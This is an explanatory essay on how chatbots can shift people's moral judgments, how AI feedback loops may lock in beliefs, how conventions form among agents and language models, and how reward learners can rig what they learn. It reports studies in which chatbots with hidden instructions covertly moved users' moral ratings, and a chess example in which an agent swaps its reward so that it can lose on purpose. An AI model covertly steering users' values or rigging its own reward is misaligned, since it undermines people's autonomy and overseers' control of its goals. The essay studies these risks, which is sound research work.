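Suppose a chatbot persuades many people that it is all right to let a machine write a letter of condolence. Their survey answers change, and if a company trains its next model on those answers, the chatbot has also changed that model's training data. No survey can establish the separate claim that the chatbot has changed the moral truth. We have learned a good deal from experiments so far about changes in people's answers, but much less about changes in training data.

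### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the behaviour again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the scenarios once more about two weeks later.

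Only 26 of them had ratings in both directions. Their averages were:

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatted about other things | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report the size of these shifts as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. It was 1.576 for strictness and 0.735 for leniency immediately after the conversation, and 2.269 and 1.038 two weeks later, though their abstract gives 2.069 instead of 2.269. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large, so these effects would be remarkable.

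The reported effect sizes (d) are probably a mistake. The average rise in strictness was 1.25 points, and none of the usual ways of calculating d from the published averages and spreads gives 1.576. But if 1.576 is the standard deviation of people's changes, it gives the paper's p-value, and reading the other three figures the same way gives p-values very close to the published ones. On that reading, d for strictness was about 0.8 straight after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later, and d for leniency was about 0.5 both times. These effects are still substantial for a five-minute conversation. They don't support the claim that the influence grew stronger, and the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation.

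The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which also makes it hard to say how much of the change its arguments caused. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one the next time, whoever they have talked to. To check for this drift, Teng and colleagues split the control scenarios into those with high and low initial ratings. Neither group had moved after five minutes, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But two weeks later, the high control ratings had fallen significantly. The fall does not show in the table's control average because the low ratings rose and offset it. Some of the lasting shift towards leniency may therefore be ordinary drift.

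Discussing a case may also make people more moderate, even if the other party takes no side. Researchers could test this with a chatbot that discussed the scenario neutrally, but not with a chat about cats.

The influence extended only partly to participants' ratings of how much punishment the person deserved. An early shift in these ratings had disappeared at two weeks, except for a rise where the chatbot had argued for strictness. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the harmless one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed its purpose. Asking them directly would have been a better test.

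### Chatbots with a moral outlook

A chatbot that argues for the same moral outlook with everyone avoids the problem of always pushing people towards the middle. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two such chatbots from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from the total welfare an action would produce. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

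In half the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better outcome overall. In the other half, a similar harm does less good, so it is wrong under both outlooks. The researchers compared each person's answers across the two halves to estimate separately how strongly she objects to causing harm and how strongly she responds to the overall outcome.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their rule-based inclination and 0.98 in their welfare-based one. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The average shift was then about 72 per cent of its original size among people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot, and about 81 per cent among those who had talked to the welfare-based one.

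Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot, but because people were randomly assigned, the gap between the groups is good evidence that the chatbots influenced them. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot increased people's inclination toward rule-based judgments (d = 0.77), and the welfare-based chatbot increased their inclination toward welfare-based judgments (d = 0.67). The immediate effect appeared again in a new sample, although the same team ran both experiments and followed up with participants only in the first.

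Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but the later test used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants could have remembered their earlier decisions. Testing them on dilemmas they had never discussed would have shown whether they had kept the outlook behind those decisions.

Participants in the second experiment also gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and a ban on most private gun ownership. The researchers estimated each chatbot's effect from how much it had changed people's inclinations and how closely those inclinations were related to views on each policy. By this estimate, the rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with 10 of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered willingness to vote for each of the 11. The welfare-based chatbot had no significant effect on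 support for any policy through the inclination it strengthened.

Only the change in inclinations comes from random assignment. People who strongly object to causing harm may oppose these policies for some other reason, such as religion. If so, a chatbot could change how they answer moral dilemmas without changing how they vote.

### Changing sides, with or without trust

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, counted how many people reversed their judgments about killing one person to save five. They tested 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, on two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, the participant can divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the participant can stop the trolley by pushing a man in front of it. Each participant gave an answer, watched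 a recording of ChatGPT arguing against it, and answered again. 32.31 per cent reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma, and 36.92 per cent in the footbridge dilemma.

Some of the participants who reversed their judgment might have done so anyway. There was no control group that answered twice without hearing an argument, and people who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) has a useful design for measuring this kind of instability. Participants chose between pairs of patients who needed a transplant, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. An experiment on persuasion could use such repeats to measure how often people contradict themselves when nobody has argued with them.

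Even if ChatGPT's arguments caused every reversal, overall opinion would have moved less than these percentages suggest. About 65 per cent of participants at first approved of diverting the trolley, and ChatGPT argued against whichever side each person took. If nearly a third of each side changed their minds, approval would fall to about 55 per cent. An adviser that learns from the overall share would detect only that ten-point drop.

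General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, likewise found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but moved just as far towards a language model's advice as towards a human's in everyday dilemmas. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more but tended to move towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to rules.

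Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggest how an AI model can influence people who don't fully trust it. Participants thought the model's reasoning was logical and ethically literate, but said that it lacked empathy, and they did not treat it as a final authority. Readers who distrust an AI adviser therefore won't necessarily ignore it.

Most of these chatbots had instructions to argue for something, and people used them for only one or a few sessions. The results therefore don't measure how far ordinary chatbots, over years of use, change the moral judgments of people who mostly ask them about other things. Lyu et al. and Tamura et al. both used GPT-4o, and the models of 2026 may be more persuasive.

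### The lock-in hypothesis

In all these experiments, influence runs only from the model to people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask what happens if the model also learns from the people it has influenced. They hypothesize that this loop eventually leads a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

They first study a mathematical model in which one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same fixed number. In each round everyone makes a new measurement, with some random error. The users then take account of the AI's latest estimate, and the AI takes account of theirs. How much weight an estimate gets depends on how confident its holder is. If all the users are alike, confidence grows according to

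$$q^{\text{user}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q^{\text{user}}_t.$$

Here q is total confidence and p is the part that comes from someone's own measurements. λ<sub>1</sub> is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ<sub>2</sub> is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself.

A user treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence even though it already contains her own. Her confidence passes to the AI and returns to her multiplied by (N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>. If that product is below 1, the returned confidence fades and everyone approaches the true number. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence each round. The random errors of the first few rounds then outweigh all later measurements,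 and the whole group becomes very sure of a wrong number.

With 100 users, lock-in requires trust of only a little over 0.1 in each direction. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ<sub>2</sub>, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The danger therefore depends on whether training treats the views of a million users as a million independent pieces of evidence.

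The number that everyone is estimating is fixed. These users are wrong about something they could not change, unlike the adviser that settled at 0.4, which was right about a share it had helped to change. The model describes the realist's worry that a community will grow more certain of a moral error because it keeps hearing its own opinion back.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. One of the four topics was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American judge, had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round, another copy of the model played an expert and summarised everybody's opinions, and the simulated people consulted this expert and then revised their own opinions. Opinion on Ginsburg started out split between two opposed camps, with an average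 close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinion ended near 0.1 or 0.9.

The simulated people were instructed to consult the expert and trust it to a set degree, and they received no new evidence from any other source. They also all ran on the same underlying model, so they shared its tendencies in revising opinions. The simulations show that such a loop can produce lock-in, but they provide little evidence of how readily real people would follow the expert.

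### What real conversations show

For evidence from actual use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They removed messages that looked like automated use, extracted the concepts from the rest, and arranged these in a tree with narrow topics inside broader ones. Their main measure of diversity is

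$$D = \frac{\log|T| - \log \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\big[\,|T|/|T_{l(u,v)}|\,\big]}{\log|T|}.$$

|T| is the size of the whole tree. For two concepts u and v picked at random from people's messages, |T<sub>l(u,v)</sub>| is the size of the smallest branch that contains both. If the concepts usually have only the whole tree in common, D is close to 1. If they are all the same concept, D is 0. The main analysis kept only concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

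If the loop narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time. Among these value-laden concepts, it fell for GPT-4 users and rose for GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches. When they followed the most active users and adjusted for other differences, the estimated effect of new versions on diversity was negative on all six measures, but it was significant on only two, and not on the main one (p = 0.07).

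A sudden change on the date of a switch between versions is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences on people's conversations change slowly. But it does not show that the loop caused the change. The new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on newer human data. If it were better at certain tasks, people might bring it more of those tasks, and the diversity of their messages would fall without any change in their beliefs. The measure also records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so a town that discussed only condolence letters would score low even if its residents were evenly split on them.

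Qiu and colleagues say they are not sure why the drops occur and call the evidence preliminary. The evidence is a reason to run experiments on the loop, but it is too weak to show that the loop is already narrowing people's values.

### From people's answers to the next model

A chatbot can affect its successor only if its influence reaches the training data. One route is through the people researchers pay to label examples. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators rated how acceptable an action was in a situation shown by a picture and text. If a model's rating differed from an annotator's by at least one point, the system prompted the annotator to confirm her answer. This happened for 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios, and annotators changed 366 ratings, or about 1.7 per cent of the total. When all the rechecked examples were left out, a standard score of how well models rank the actions changed by less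 than 0.01.

Some annotators would presumably have changed their ratings after any second look, so the model's influence was probably even smaller. But annotators also wrote extra scenarios when their ratings were close to the model's, and nobody tested whether a different model would have led them to write different scenarios. A model might change a dataset more by affecting which scenarios people write than by changing how they rate them.

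The other route is through ordinary text, which companies collect in bulk to train language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave, to test whether it affected the models' own behaviour. Adding artificial documents about AI systems that misbehave made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models behave as intended weakened both effects but did not remove them.

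A published prediction about AI can therefore help make itself true, much as an adviser's figure can. But Tice and colleagues deliberately added many extra documents to the training data. Their experiment shows that what people write about AI affects a model, but it does not show how much earlier models have influenced that writing.

### How to measure the whole loop

The feedback strength of the whole loop would be how far the next model's position moves for each unit that the current model's position moves. No known study measures this, and it can't be calculated by combining existing results because they use different scales. One experiment records ratings of immorality, another moral inclinations, and a third how models behave. The persuasion experiments also didn't place the chatbot's position on the same scale as people's answers, so they don't give a feedback strength even for the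 step from model to people.

A suitable experiment would need separate communities, because people pass on what a chatbot tells them. Suppose researchers recruit 40 groups of 100 people and give each group its own adviser on condolence letters. In 20 groups, chosen at random, the first adviser is fairly sceptical and rates the practice at 0.3. In the others it is fairly favourable and rates it at 0.7. After a month the researchers survey everyone, train a second adviser for each group on that group's answers, and ask the new advisers for their ratings. The feedback strength of the loop is then

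$$G = \frac{\bar\theta_2(0.7) - \bar\theta_2(0.3)}{0.7 - 0.3},$$

where the numerator is the difference between the second advisers' average ratings in the two sets of groups. If those averages were 0.55 and 0.35, G would be 0.5. If groups differ from one another by about ten points anyway and sampling adds another five, the estimate would typically be within about 0.09 of the true value.

Other groups should have an adviser that discusses the letters without taking a side, to separate the effect of its position from the effect of discussion. In some groups, the researchers could train the second adviser on answers from people who had never met the first one. The first adviser could then influence people but not the second adviser's training data. Comparing these groups after several rounds with groups where it did affect the data would show how much that feedback adds. Using starting positions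 from 0.1 to 0.9 would also show whether different communities settle on different answers. The surveys should repeat some questions to measure noise, and include new dilemmas to test whether a change extends beyond the cases people discussed.

Qiu and colleagues point out that companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run randomised studies of the feedback loop between chatbots and their users. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users. That would be a cheap way to measure how people respond, but to study the whole loop, the researchers would also need their own model to train on those responses.

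## Norms that exist because agents follow them

A chatbot that argues about condolence letters can change what people say about them, but whether it changes what is right depends on a disputed view of ethics. The rules of the road are an easier case. Drivers ought to keep right in countries where other drivers do, because the others do, and they have no such duty where people keep left. A new driver learns the rule by watching other drivers, and when she follows it, she gives the next driver one more reason to follow it.

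### How keeping right becomes a duty

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. If both keep right or both keep left, neither would gain by switching alone. Nothing about the road itself makes either side better.

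The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built his account of conventions on problems like this. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, quotes his final definition. A regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if, in almost every instance of some recurring situation:

1. almost everyone conforms to it;
2. almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
3. almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
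4. almost everyone wants any further person to conform, provided that almost everyone does;
5. almost everyone would want the same for some alternative regularity, if almost everyone conformed to that instead.

All this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, because people could have settled on something else.

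A convention can arise without anyone proposing it. Suppose an island has 100 drivers and no rule, and 60 of them happen to keep right. Each week, every driver adopts the side used by at least two of the last three oncoming drivers. If a share q of drivers keep right, the chance that at least two of three do so is 3q² − 2q³. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the community that likes to agree, although here nobody publishes a figure. On average the share rises from 60 per cent to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97, and after six weeks almost everyone keeps right.

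At the start, a driver who kept right still met four cars in ten on her own side of the road, so keeping right was only slightly safer than keeping left. Six weeks later, keeping left would be deadly. No single driver contributed much to this change. In the early weeks, a driver who switched from left to right would lead only one or two others to switch the following week. Each driver could therefore treat the practice as fixed and learn it by ordinary methods, even though the drivers were creating it together.

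Lewis also argued that people *ought* to follow conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a person who conforms does what others prefer her to do and what she herself prefers, given what they do. Other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both sets of preferences. People who see someone break a convention will also tend to reproach or distrust her.

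Margaret Gilbert objects that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could follow a convention without regarding it as a norm or reproaching anyone who broke it. Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, argues on empirical grounds that Lewis's account misses an important aspect of real conventions by leaving norms out of the definition. The objection matters little for driving conventions, because the danger of a crash is already a reason why drivers ought to follow them, but it matters more for etiquette, where breaking a convention may hurt nobody.

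A convention may not need a group. Lewis briefly suggested that a convention might hold between the same person at different times, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that such cases are common and should count as conventions. An adviser that retrains every week could have conventions with its own earlier versions, such as the threshold at which it starts to call a practice "acceptable".

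### Agents that assume there are rules to learn

The island's drivers only copied what they saw. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) presents artificial agents that infer explicit rules and then obey them.

The agents live in a small simulated world with apple orchards and a river. Eating an apple earns 1 point. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so a group that picks every apple and never cleans the river will soon run out. Each agent has a marked territory and an appearance that identifies it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

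A learner considers 68 possible norms, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. Some are sensible, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, or a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty. Others are pointless, such as "don't move while facing east". The learner starts by giving each norm a probability of 5 per cent. When it sees another agent take an action a, it updates its belief in each norm ν by Bayes' rule:

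$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)\,P_t(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}.$$

Here s is the current state of the world and h is the history so far. Q<sup>ν</sup>(s, a) is the long-run reward that the other agent could expect from a if ν were the only norm in force. Breaking a norm carries a penalty, so the learner expects others to avoid what the norm forbids.

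For example, suppose a hungry agent would walk past a neighbour's apple 90 per cent of the time if there were a norm against taking it, and 30 per cent of the time if there weren't. Each time the learner sees an agent pass up such an apple, it triples its odds that the norm exists. Six such sightings raise the probability of the norm from 5 per cent to 97 per cent. A single theft would then lower it to 85 per cent.

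The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and is trying to follow them while pursuing their own interests, so it does not need to work out what each of them believes. In some experiments, it then follows every norm it considers at least 95 per cent likely. In others, it uses Thompson sampling to choose a set of norms to follow, and redraws the set every 10 or 15 steps. It loses 1 point, the value of an apple, whenever it breaks a prohibition it believes in.

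In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while methods that learn habits from punishment, without representing rules, have needed millions. It had trouble with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

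The learner also adopted many norms that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. One imaginary norm was "don't move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty". Nobody ever did, but only because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

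Among learners, an imaginary norm can become real. Oldenburg and Tan also put three learners together with no experienced agents and no norms to begin with. If one of them happened to try out a norm, the others took its behaviour as evidence of an established rule and became more likely to follow the rule themselves. Their beliefs eventually converged. "Don't move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty" seems to have emerged in 8 of the 13 runs, and "don't move while facing east" in 6. (The published table gives 0.61 and 0.46 "per cent", which must be fractions, since 13 runs cannot produce such small percentages.)

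The agents in Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in made a similar mistake when they treated one another's guesses as independent evidence, and they became certain of a wrong number. Here the mistake leads to a true belief, because once everyone believes in the norm and follows it, the group has that norm.

Standing still while facing east benefits nobody. The norm lasts because the agents dislike breaking any norm they believe in. It isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because an agent gains nothing by following it when the others do. Oldenburg and Tan point out that once the agents' beliefs have converged, the norms are guaranteed to remain stable if the agents dislike violations strongly enough, whatever the norms require. They expect agents would develop more useful norms if the agents chose more strategically which ones to obey.

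Useful norms can also die out. The group's total reward kept rising and few orchards dried up while the five original norms were in force, but the orchards dried up quickly without them. In another experiment, six agents had limited lives, and a newborn with no knowledge of the norms replaced each agent that died. The ban on taking too many apples survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when lives lasted 600. A newborn cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also redrew their norms every 10 steps and often abandoned a duty halfway through, which left less evidence of the duty. Once nobody follows the duty, a newborn is correct to think that its society has no such norm, even though the river still needs cleaning.

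### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied conventions in groups of language models. Most of their groups had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five interactions. The instructions described 100 rounds with a single partner and did not mention a group, although the partner kept changing.

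All four models nevertheless developed group-wide conventions. Three did so within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet.

The researchers then reduced the choice to Q or M. Agents with no history picked the two letters about equally often, but the groups mostly settled on M. To test how firmly a convention held, the researchers added agents who always chose the other letter and looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else.

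| Model | Groups that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents who all used Q switched to M without any pressure. At the other extreme, overturning M among Llama 2 agents took a majority, two thirds of the group. According to Ashery and colleagues, controlled experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent.

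The preference for M came from how agents reacted to failure. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match twice, most recently by playing Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When it had instead just played M against Q, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this added up as agents met. Claude's split of 26 to 14 is weaker evidence, because a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

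A developer who tested a single Llama 3.1 agent without any history would therefore have found no preference between Q and M, and could not have predicted that every group would choose M. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers also need to test models in groups. Moral advisers may need such tests too, if copies of one model in different towns respond to one another's verdicts. But the experiment used old models, arbitrary letters and instructions to maximise points. Ashery and colleagues leave to future work whether models would settle as readily on a rule about, say, gender or race.

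### Conventions that wrong people

One of Lewis's examples shows why learning a convention may not be learning morality. He describes a few firms that dominate a market and are content to match one another's prices. A firm that charges more than the others loses customers, and one that charges less provokes retaliation, so each sets the price it expects the others to set. A new firm could learn this convention perfectly and know nothing about what a fair price would be. Lewis's argument that people ought to conform counts the preferences of the firms but not those of their customers. His qualification "other things being equal" allows for the customers' preferences, but the convention contains no information about them.

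People may also suffer from a convention they follow. Suppose two people meet on a pavement so narrow that one must step into the road. The person who walks on gets 2, the person who steps aside gets 1, and both get 0 if they collide or both step aside. The custom that the poor step aside for the rich solves this problem, as does the custom that whoever is going uphill walks on. Lewis's third condition fits such cases badly because the two people want different outcomes. Verbeek argues, however, that conventions can arise where interests conflict.

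Oldenburg and Tan's learner could learn either custom. Many of its candidate norms already assign duties by appearance, such as "if you look like a cleaner, clean the river". If the list included "if you look poor, step aside", the same update would raise that norm's probability as people complied, and the learner would then obey it.

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who held that moral truths result from social conventions, would say such a norm can be true relative to the society that has it. The encyclopedia illustrates his view with one society that regards infanticide as horrific and another that regards it as routine and necessary. Many critics find this unacceptable because they think the norm against murder holds everywhere, whatever people do. Verbeek reports that most conventionalists limit their claim to the rules Hume grouped under "justice", such as those governing property and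 promises.

Verbeek replies to the critics that whether someone should comply with a norm is a separate question from whether anyone can justify it. A poor man may have good reason to step aside, because he will get hurt if he doesn't, even though nobody could justify the custom to him.

A learner can answer both questions if it combines a fixed principle with changing facts. The principle might be to keep conventions that are useful and fair to everyone they affect, and to work against those that aren't. When a country switches from driving on the right to driving on the left, drivers' duties change under the same principle. The pricing convention does not meet this principle because it harms customers, and neither does standing still while facing east, because it is useless.

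### Moral guard rails

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes building such fixed principles into the learner. He cites as a warning Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was making hateful remarks within a day. Olson argues that a system that learns only from data has true moral beliefs only if it is lucky in its teachers. He would give it a few very general moral axioms, such as one against harming others, to constrain what it learns. The system could then treat a hateful message as evidence of what some people think should be done, but reject it as an answer to what should be done.

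He also proposes a test, based on research into how children distinguish morality from convention. Researchers first train the system on correct verdicts, then on reversed ones, including false exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". Its moral verdicts should stay the same while its conventional ones change. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus built a learner with moral prohibitions and rules for reasoning about duties. They report that after hostile training, it still judged moral situations correctly and could still learn conventions. This is encouraging, but the prohibitions were bound to survive because training could not override them. Recognising which new cases a prohibition covers is harder, and Olson says that a system will need a lot of experience to know what counts as harm.

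The test also has trouble with cases that are partly moral and partly conventional. Olson notes that driving on the right is a convention that can become a moral norm, because there are moral reasons to coordinate. The learner should change its verdict if the new data show that everyone now keeps left, but if the data come from a liar, changing it could kill someone. The learner can't determine which has happened from an axiom against harm, so it has to check how people actually drive.

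Olson raises a more basic objection to his own proposal, which is that the system's programmers supply the axioms and so may simply be replacing the authority of Twitter users with their own. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but he still thinks researchers need to work on a more independent foundation.

### Whether this is ordinary learning after all

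Given a fixed principle, "one ought to keep right" seems to become an ordinary claim about circumstances, much like the claim that lead melts at a certain temperature under a certain pressure. Lewis argues this way from the premise that, other things being equal, one ought to do what suits both oneself and others. That premise is not itself a convention. Drivers make it true that people keep right, and it then follows from the premise that one ought to keep right. A realist can accept this without conceding that anyone's conduct changes a basic moral truth.

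The learner still has a harder job than the physicist. Driving on the left and driving on the right both satisfy the principle, so the first drivers can't use it to choose a side. Their choice will depend on their attempts to predict one another. The learner may also misread the practice. For example, when a farmer fails to catch a cleaner, it may infer that farmers have no duty to pay. These difficulties concern a social fact that changes, and the methods for learning a response rule apply to it, with the same limits.

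The reply is less secure if the learner also has to learn what "fair" means. People who grew up stepping aside for the rich may say in a survey that the custom is fair. If fairness doesn't depend on what they think, the survey is poor evidence and the learner needs a better source. But if fairness is a matter of convention, the supposedly fixed principle can change along with the practices it is used to judge. Verbeek finds a tension in how Lewis's theory justifies norms, and concludes that every way of resolving it brings back the complaint that moral norms become contingent in some form.

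In matters of etiquette, the learner may have no deeper principle to consult. Gilbert imagines a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few people still send them. A guest who sends none may do nothing immoral and act against none of her own desires, yet many would say she ought to have written. A learner that counted only notes would conclude that the convention had ended. Verbeek therefore defines conventions by what people expect of one another rather than by what they do. To learn whether it is good manners to send a condolence letter written by a chatbot, an artificial adviser would also have to ask people about those expectations, and publishing the figure it finds could change them.

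## Reward learners that can steer what they learn

Suppose the adviser on condolence letters also writes them, and its designers reward it for serving whatever the community turns out to value. If people are happy with a letter a chatbot writes in seconds, the adviser can earn a high reward with little work. If they want help finding their own words, each letter takes a long conversation and earns less. The adviser can therefore gain by making people easier to please, whereas one that only predicts opinion can gain by making its readers more predictable.

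An algorithm usually finishes inferring a reward function before an agent starts to maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do both at once, so their actions affect the evidence about what they should be trying to achieve.

### A child asks a parent about careers

In their main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", her reward function is R<sub>B</sub>, and she gets a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", her reward function is R<sub>D</sub>, and she gets a reward of 1, because it is harder to succeed as a doctor.

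A history h records everything the agent did and observed. The learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) once the history is complete. The agent also has a prior ξ over environments, each of which settles what either parent would say. If it follows the policy π, its expected reward is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The history appears twice after the second summation sign because it determines both how well the agent does and which reward function scores it. The agent can therefore raise V by doing better under a given function or by ending up with one that gives higher rewards. Whether the child can raise V in the second way depends on what she believes about her parents.

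| What the child believes | Average reward if she asks her mother | If she asks her father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the reward function and the agent only finds out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments μ, such that

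$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

When the parents agree, banking is right in the world where both recommend it, and medicine is right in the other world. The child can find out which world they are in by asking either parent. This is ordinary learning, like finding the melting point of lead.

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the *average* reward function it ends up with. That average is

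$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

and it must be the same for every policy, from every point in the history onwards. In the second row of the table, the average is half of R<sub>B</sub> plus half of R<sub>D</sub> whichever parent the child asks. Yet no rule η exists. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks her mother becomes certain of banking, so η would have to assign banking to this world. A child who asks her father becomes certain of medicine, so η would have to assign medicine to it. The right career in this world depends on whom she asks.

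Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show the harm this can do. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it gains when its opponent wins. The chance that a white victory will be rewarded is the same with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

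In the third row, the child picks her career by picking a parent. The process is riggable, and Armstrong and colleagues remark that it isn't really learning.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and so the same best policies. The construction can produce strange rewards. For the second row, it gives the child the reward function 1.5R<sub>B</sub> − 0.5R<sub>D</sub> in the world where both parents say "banker", although neither parent asked her to avoid succeeding as a doctor. An uninfluenceable process therefore guarantees only that the agent can't influence which reward function it learns, and that function may still be a bad one.

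### A needless question and an avoided one

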